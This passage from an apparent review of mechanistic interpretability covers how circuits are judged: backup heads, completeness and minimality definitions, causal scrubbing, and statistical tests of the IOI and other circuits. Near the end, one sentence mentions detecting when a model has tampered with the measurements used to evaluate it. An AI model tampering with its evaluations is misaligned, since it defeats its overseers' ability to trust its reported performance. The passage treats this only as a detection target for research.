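In the OR model both circuits are running, so an explanation that omits one of them is clearly incomplete. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin describe a different case, a model with a backup head, in which node B₁ does part of the task and inhibits B₂, which takes over only if B₁ is ablated. The circuit without B₂ is faithful and minimal but not complete. They regard requiring B₂ as a design decision that one can argue for or against.

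The argument against including B₂ in the circuit is that it does nothing on any normal prompt. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard example of this kind from the philosophy of causation to circuits. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet she broke it and Billy didn't. We can recover that judgement by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, since the bottle would then not have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

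Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with attention heads by fixing later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. When they replaced the name movers' outputs and let the rest of the network respond, the effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With later heads fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A method that scores groups of heads by simple ablation would therefore rank the backups above the name movers.

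These numbers are also evidence against the premise that the backup heads are idle before ablation. Their effect of 0.60 is about half that of the name movers, and Gong and colleagues likewise found the backups contributing directly before any ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fall somewhere between a second circuit that is always active and one that activates only when other heads fail.

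Whether a circuit should include a truly idle backup depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how the model produces "Mary" can omit the backup, but one used to delete the behaviour or predict what happens after an edit must include it, because the edit activates the backup. The original definition of completeness assumes the explanation will be used for such edits, so a circuit that fails it may still be a good account of the unedited model.

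### Removing the whole circuit

Much later work replaces the search over subsets with a single experiment, which ablates the circuit and measures what the rest of the model can still do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines completeness as

(m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where C̄ is everything outside the circuit and the other terms are as in the faithfulness score of *MIB*. The ideal is 0, which means that the model cannot do the task without the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues use accuracy for the same purpose and call the property necessity.

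Up to rescaling, this is the original incompleteness score with K set to the whole circuit. It shows that C₁ is incomplete in the OR example, because the model still scores 3 after C₁ is removed, which gives a completeness of 1. But ablating the first MLP of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference, so this measure would count that MLP alone as a complete IOI circuit. The new completeness score is therefore informative only alongside faithfulness, which the MLP alone would fail. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures.

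Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why faithfulness and completeness require different connections. They sort connections into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that is complete in the new sense needs every OR and ADDER input but only one input from each AND gate, since removing one disables the gate. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to omit the remaining OR inputs, which act as backups.

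Chen and colleagues identify the gates by running two searches, one with noising and one with denoising. Noising (destroying the signal in a normal run) detects AND inputs, because corrupting any one of them does damage, but it tends to miss OR inputs. Denoising (restoring the signal in a corrupted run) detects OR inputs but tends to miss AND inputs. Edges that only noising finds are classed as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. The two searches must return circuits of about the same size, or some ADDER edges will be misclassified.

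One experiment checked the classes on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing a second edge increased the damage. These results were partly guaranteed to fit the classes, because noising had already selected edges by the damage they do, but comparing the removal of one edge with the removal of two still tests the classes.

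Removing the circuit can also damage the model's performance on other tasks, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues use two measures. "Kill" is the share of task performance lost when the circuit is ablated, which equals 1 minus the completeness score above if the replacement values are the same. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one fast gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, meaning that ablating the heads it picked damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

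Their own search method scores sets of heads together, so it can measure the joint effect of a head and its backup. Its gains so far are modest. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, it reached a net score of 0.48 with default settings, compared with 0.47 for ranking heads by their individual signed effects. Picking the best settings for each task raised its score to 0.54. Pinning later heads put the name movers back on top in the IOI example, but pinning all later heads during the search lowered every score on GPT-2 small.

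### Minimality after Wang and colleagues

The definition of minimality has also changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues report it as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, which measures the circuit's size but not whether each edge is needed. Other work defines it by deletion. The procedure in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes through the circuit's components repeatedly, removing any that the circuit can lose while staying faithful, until no more can be removed.

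On the OR model, this gives the opposite answer to the original definition. Starting from C₁ and C₂ together, deletion removes one of them entirely, because the other keeps the circuit faithful, and the resulting circuit is minimal but incomplete. A researcher who wants both properties in their original sense cannot prune this way.

Deleting nodes one at a time does not remove the cancelling pair either, because removing one constant node without the other breaks the circuit. *LAWFUL* (2026) tries eight random deletion orders and keeps the smallest result, which helps when the order matters, but not when every possible first deletion breaks the circuit. *LAWFUL* therefore claims only that no single component added since the previous stage of its search can be removed, not that the circuit is globally minimal.

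Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied all three criteria to a much larger circuit. They studied how language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence when given a dozen labelled examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads look up the matching examples and copy their labels, and two dozen "brake" heads work against whichever label came last. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

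A first circuit of 79 heads fell short of the model's margin by 0.28 with symbols as labels and by 0.47 with rare words. A later version with 189 heads exceeded it by 0.89 and 1.26, respectively. Gao and Gao treat the larger circuit as the better one and call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers does not hurt performance. But the original definition also counts an overshoot as a gap, so by that measure the larger circuit is further from the model than the smaller one. Gao and Gao also did not test subsets K. Their second check of completeness tested whether the groups of heads keep their function on new prompts, which guards against selection by chance but would not reveal a missing backup.

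Gao and Gao openly depart from the original minimality criterion. No single reader or brake is necessary. Ablating the most important reader causes a loss of 0.09, while ablating twenty readers together causes a loss of 0.74. No head writes more than 0.2 directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and Gao and Gao describe whole populations of heads instead of a minimal set. They acknowledge that the original criterion is weaker than the one their heads fail, since it lets a head count as necessary once others are removed, and that they have not run it. When many heads do similar work, that conditional test is the relevant one, because it would show whether a given reader contributes anything once most of the others are removed, or whether some of the 189 heads could be dropped.

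## Causal scrubbing and other tests of an explanation

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test which heads belong in a circuit, but not whether the heads do what the explanation says. Wang and colleagues describe the duplicate token heads as passing on the position of the first "John". If they had described those heads as counting commas, the circuit would still have scored 87%, because the measurement doesn't use the description.

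*Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that also tests the description of what each component does. It is by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI circuit, and Buck Shlegeris is an author of both works. Any claim about what a component computes implies that some changes inside the model should make no difference. If a head only records whether a name is repeated, for example, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in another such sentence. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once and measures how much worse the model gets.

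### How the replacements work

The researcher writes the explanation as a second, simpler graph and matches each of its nodes to a node of the model. In Redwood Research's example, the model takes three numbers as input. Nodes A, B and C process them, and node D combines the results into an answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are irrelevant.

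If this explanation is right, a tester can replace a node's output with its output on any input that is equivalent for that node. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's outputs on these two inputs are interchangeable. D's outputs are too, but B's are not, because the second number is greater than 3 only in (5, 6, 7). The tester can also replace anything irrelevant with its value on a random input, including C's output and the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

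The algorithm combines both kinds of replacement, working backwards from the output. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.

1. For D, pick a random input with the same answer, such as (0, 9, 2).
2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (0, 9, 2) on whether the first number is greater than 3. It is not, so (2, 8, 1) will do.
3. For B, pick an input that agrees with (0, 9, 2) on the second number, such as (1, 4, 6).
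4. For C, pick any input.
5. Compute A from the 2 and B from the 4, with random values for their other inputs, and then compute D.

A now receives a 2 instead of a 5, so its output should change from yes to no. B's output and the final answer should both still be yes. If the answer often changes, part of the hypothesis is wrong. For example, A might also respond to the third number.

The tester repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The score is the share of performance recovered:

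(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

Here L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well on average as the original, and 0% means it does no better than if its outputs were unrelated to the inputs.

Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a node treats alike. The claims that a node computes "greater than 3" and that it computes "at most 3" divide the inputs the same way, so they allow the same replacements and get the same score.

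### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing is a form of resample ablation because it replaces a component's output with one the component produces on some other input. Redwood Research argues for this choice on the grounds that a component doesn't matter if it carries no information about the current input that the model needs for the task. Swapping in the output from a random input removes that information and keeps everything that is typical of the component. This definition doesn't require the model to tolerate every possible output, since a huge number in the wrong place would break almost any model.

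Zero and mean ablation can do more than remove the information a component carries. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Its mean is 0, a value later components never received in training, so they may respond to it unpredictably. Mean ablation also removes the variation in the output, which later components may rely on even if the variation carries no relevant information.

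Resampling gives a single component a realistic value, but causal scrubbing replaces many components at once. The most detailed hypothesis that Redwood Research tested combines values from up to 51 inputs. Although each value is realistic, the combination may never occur in a normal run, which could partly explain a low score.

### Scores for three explanations

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the basic explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The team then added claims about where these heads get their information.

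| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Basic claim, plus the inputs of 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Basic claim, plus the inputs of 2.1 | 84% |
| Basic claim, plus both | 72% |

The more detailed explanation scores lower because it allows more replacements, each of which can reveal a mistake. It is not necessarily a worse account of the model than the vaguer ones.

Even 72% is a weaker result than it sounds. The original model is almost always certain and almost always right, so shuffling the answers makes it confidently wrong and raises its loss to 4.30. Against that baseline, a score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A predictor that ignored the sequence and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the actual share in the data, would have a loss of only 0.57. The researchers still think the explanation is meaningful, because the scrubbed model is overconfident and they expect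 that adjusting its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess.

The team also studied induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The usual account is that such a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account recovered only 35%. The researchers then let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed more information from the first layer to reach it, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens. The score rose to 86%, or 89% according to the more detailed *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The low initial score showed that the simple account was missing something. But some of the later gain comes from claiming less, because the test no longer scrubs the pathways added to the explanation.

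Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the IOI circuit, tested it with causal scrubbing. He let the MLPs work normally on every path and scrubbed all heads outside the circuit. The logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. In a stricter version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it was 22% of the original. In both versions, the standard deviation across prompts was more than half the model's average logit difference.

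Variengien gives two reasons why 50% is so far below the original 87%. Resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also keeps only specified paths, whereas the original test kept whole heads with all their connections. These reasons are plausible but may not fully explain the gap. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges, the IOI circuit scored above 100%, and resampling did not lower that score significantly. The experiments differ in other ways too, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

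He concludes that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. The result made him less confident in the explanation, though not enough to strongly question the paper's claims.

### How a false explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing doesn't penalise vagueness. If a model is always right, an explanation with a single node labelled "computes the correct answer" scores 100%, because it only allows replacements between inputs with the same answer.

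It also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it does little to separate features that usually do. An early explanation of the parenthesis model left out the check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis but still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the first score alone would not have shown what was missing.

A false explanation can also pass because the score compares averages. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions according to whether they contain an even number of words, and be right half the time. A false explanation would be that its answer doesn't depend on the question. Causal scrubbing then swaps in answers to other questions, which changes many individual answers but leaves the model right half the time, so the average loss is the same and the explanation passes. Comparing the original and scrubbed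 models on each input would expose the error. But an explanation would then have to account for every random quirk of the model, including those that don't affect its average performance, which is why the team preferred averages.

Components that work against the answer cause a similar problem. Redwood Research points out that an explanation that omits the negative name movers can overestimate how much the other heads contribute, which can hide the fact that it also omits some heads that help. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most. If a researcher had left out the negative heads, the score would change when the adversary added them.

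Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. A replacement is possible only if the dataset contains another input with exactly the right property, which is a problem for rare properties and for quantities that vary continuously. The algorithm can also be very slow, because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

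### What counts as a good score

A few months after the post appeared, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. They would have taken a score of 95% to mean that an explanation was basically right, but a much lower one could mean that it was right apart from some minor factors, or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher cited "numbers like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations, without explaining why these differ from the published results. The figures are much closer to the two IOI scores, so this may be a slip.

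One way to give a score meaning is to compare it with what other circuits achieve. Claudia Shi and colleagues do this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which tests circuits and not descriptions of what their parts compute. They begin with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance is 10 percentage points, so the circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time.
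- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the score of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. An edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that it matters more than fewer than 90% of these.

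They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from models compiled by Tracr, so the correct circuit is known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

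The two circuits that fail everything are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence for a circuit than it looks. A circuit passes when the data don't show a clear violation, so a bad circuit could pass if there were too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that scored 3 logits higher than the model on half of the prompts and 3 lower on the rest would pass.

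The more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones of various sizes. The IOI and greater-than circuits are significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But both could be smaller, since Shi's team removed about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful.

Another flexible test measures the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of its model. But for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when the replacement values came from a prompt with its key words changed, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

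### Judging explanations by their use

In a later review in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris still considered its measure the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He thought its main contribution was negative, in that it showed induction heads were less simple than many people believed, gave "mediocre results for IOI", and helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. He gave two reasons why few others adopted the method: it is tedious to implement, and it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve.

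Shlegeris doubts that anyone has very faithfully explained a model larger than a toy, or ever will. He therefore recommends that researchers judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

One commenter objected that the method had been useful on small models. The commenter had used it to check a published explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. These results show that explanations can pass causal scrubbing, but they don't contradict Shlegeris, whose doubts are about larger models. The same commenter agreed that low scores partly explained the method's limited use. Another commenter worried that the test was too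 strict a standard for judging whether a circuit is genuine. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Explaining half of a behaviour may be enough to learn something about how models work, but not to rule out a dangerous mechanism in the other half.

Wang and colleagues had already run a small practical test by using their explanation to predict when GPT-2 small would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. In one passage, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, a second sentence mentions that David had a good day, and the last sentence stops after "Elizabeth decided to give a bone to". With passages like this, the model gave a higher probability to the wrong name, here "Elizabeth", in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts.

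The prediction was right, and one team member came up with it in about an hour. But the researchers acknowledge that they could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit if they had experimented a little longer. A more convincing test would compare people who know the explanation with people who don't.

The prediction also came from the verbal explanation, not from running the circuit. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone on similar sentences, it favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. A prediction based on the isolated circuit would therefore have underestimated how many mistakes the model makes.

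### Rival explanations

In every ordinary IOI sentence, the repeated name is the giver's name. The rules "discard the repeated name" and "discard the giver" therefore always lead to the same answer, and causal scrubbing on these prompts can't show which rule the model follows.

The sentences about David and Elizabeth do distinguish the two rules, since both names are repeated but only Elizabeth gives anything. The extra mention of David causes many more errors, which should not happen if the model simply discards the giver. But the model still prefers David in 76.6% of cases, and it would have no reason to do so if it discarded every repeated name. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t* also points out that the published rule does not cover this case. A third rule, discarding mainly the name repeated most recently, would fit both results. More varied prompts can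 thus rule out some explanations, but several may remain.

Another way to eliminate explanations is to test changes that should alter the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the causal abstraction framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this framework, the tester also swaps values between inputs, but checks whether the model's output changes as the simpler graph predicts. For example, the model with three numbers answers yes to (5, 0, 7). If the tester replaces A's output with its output on (1, 0, 7), the answer should become no. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged, so it never directly checks a predicted change like this.

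Causal abstraction isn't strictly better than causal scrubbing. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* examines both, along with a third method, locally consistent abstractions, and finds that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. An explanation that passes one of these tests may therefore still fail another.

Even the choice of components may not be unique. In the OR model, for example, a search for small circuits could return either of the two identical circuits. *ScrubID* offers three ways to detect this. They measure how much the most faithful circuits disagree in the worst case, how consistent the results are when the search is repeated, and how often a component is necessary in one good circuit but not in another. *ScrubID* first checks these measures on artificial examples with planted redundancy, then applies them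 to IOI and two other tasks. The measures cover only the circuits that a search has found, so agreement among those doesn't rule out a different circuit that the search never tried.
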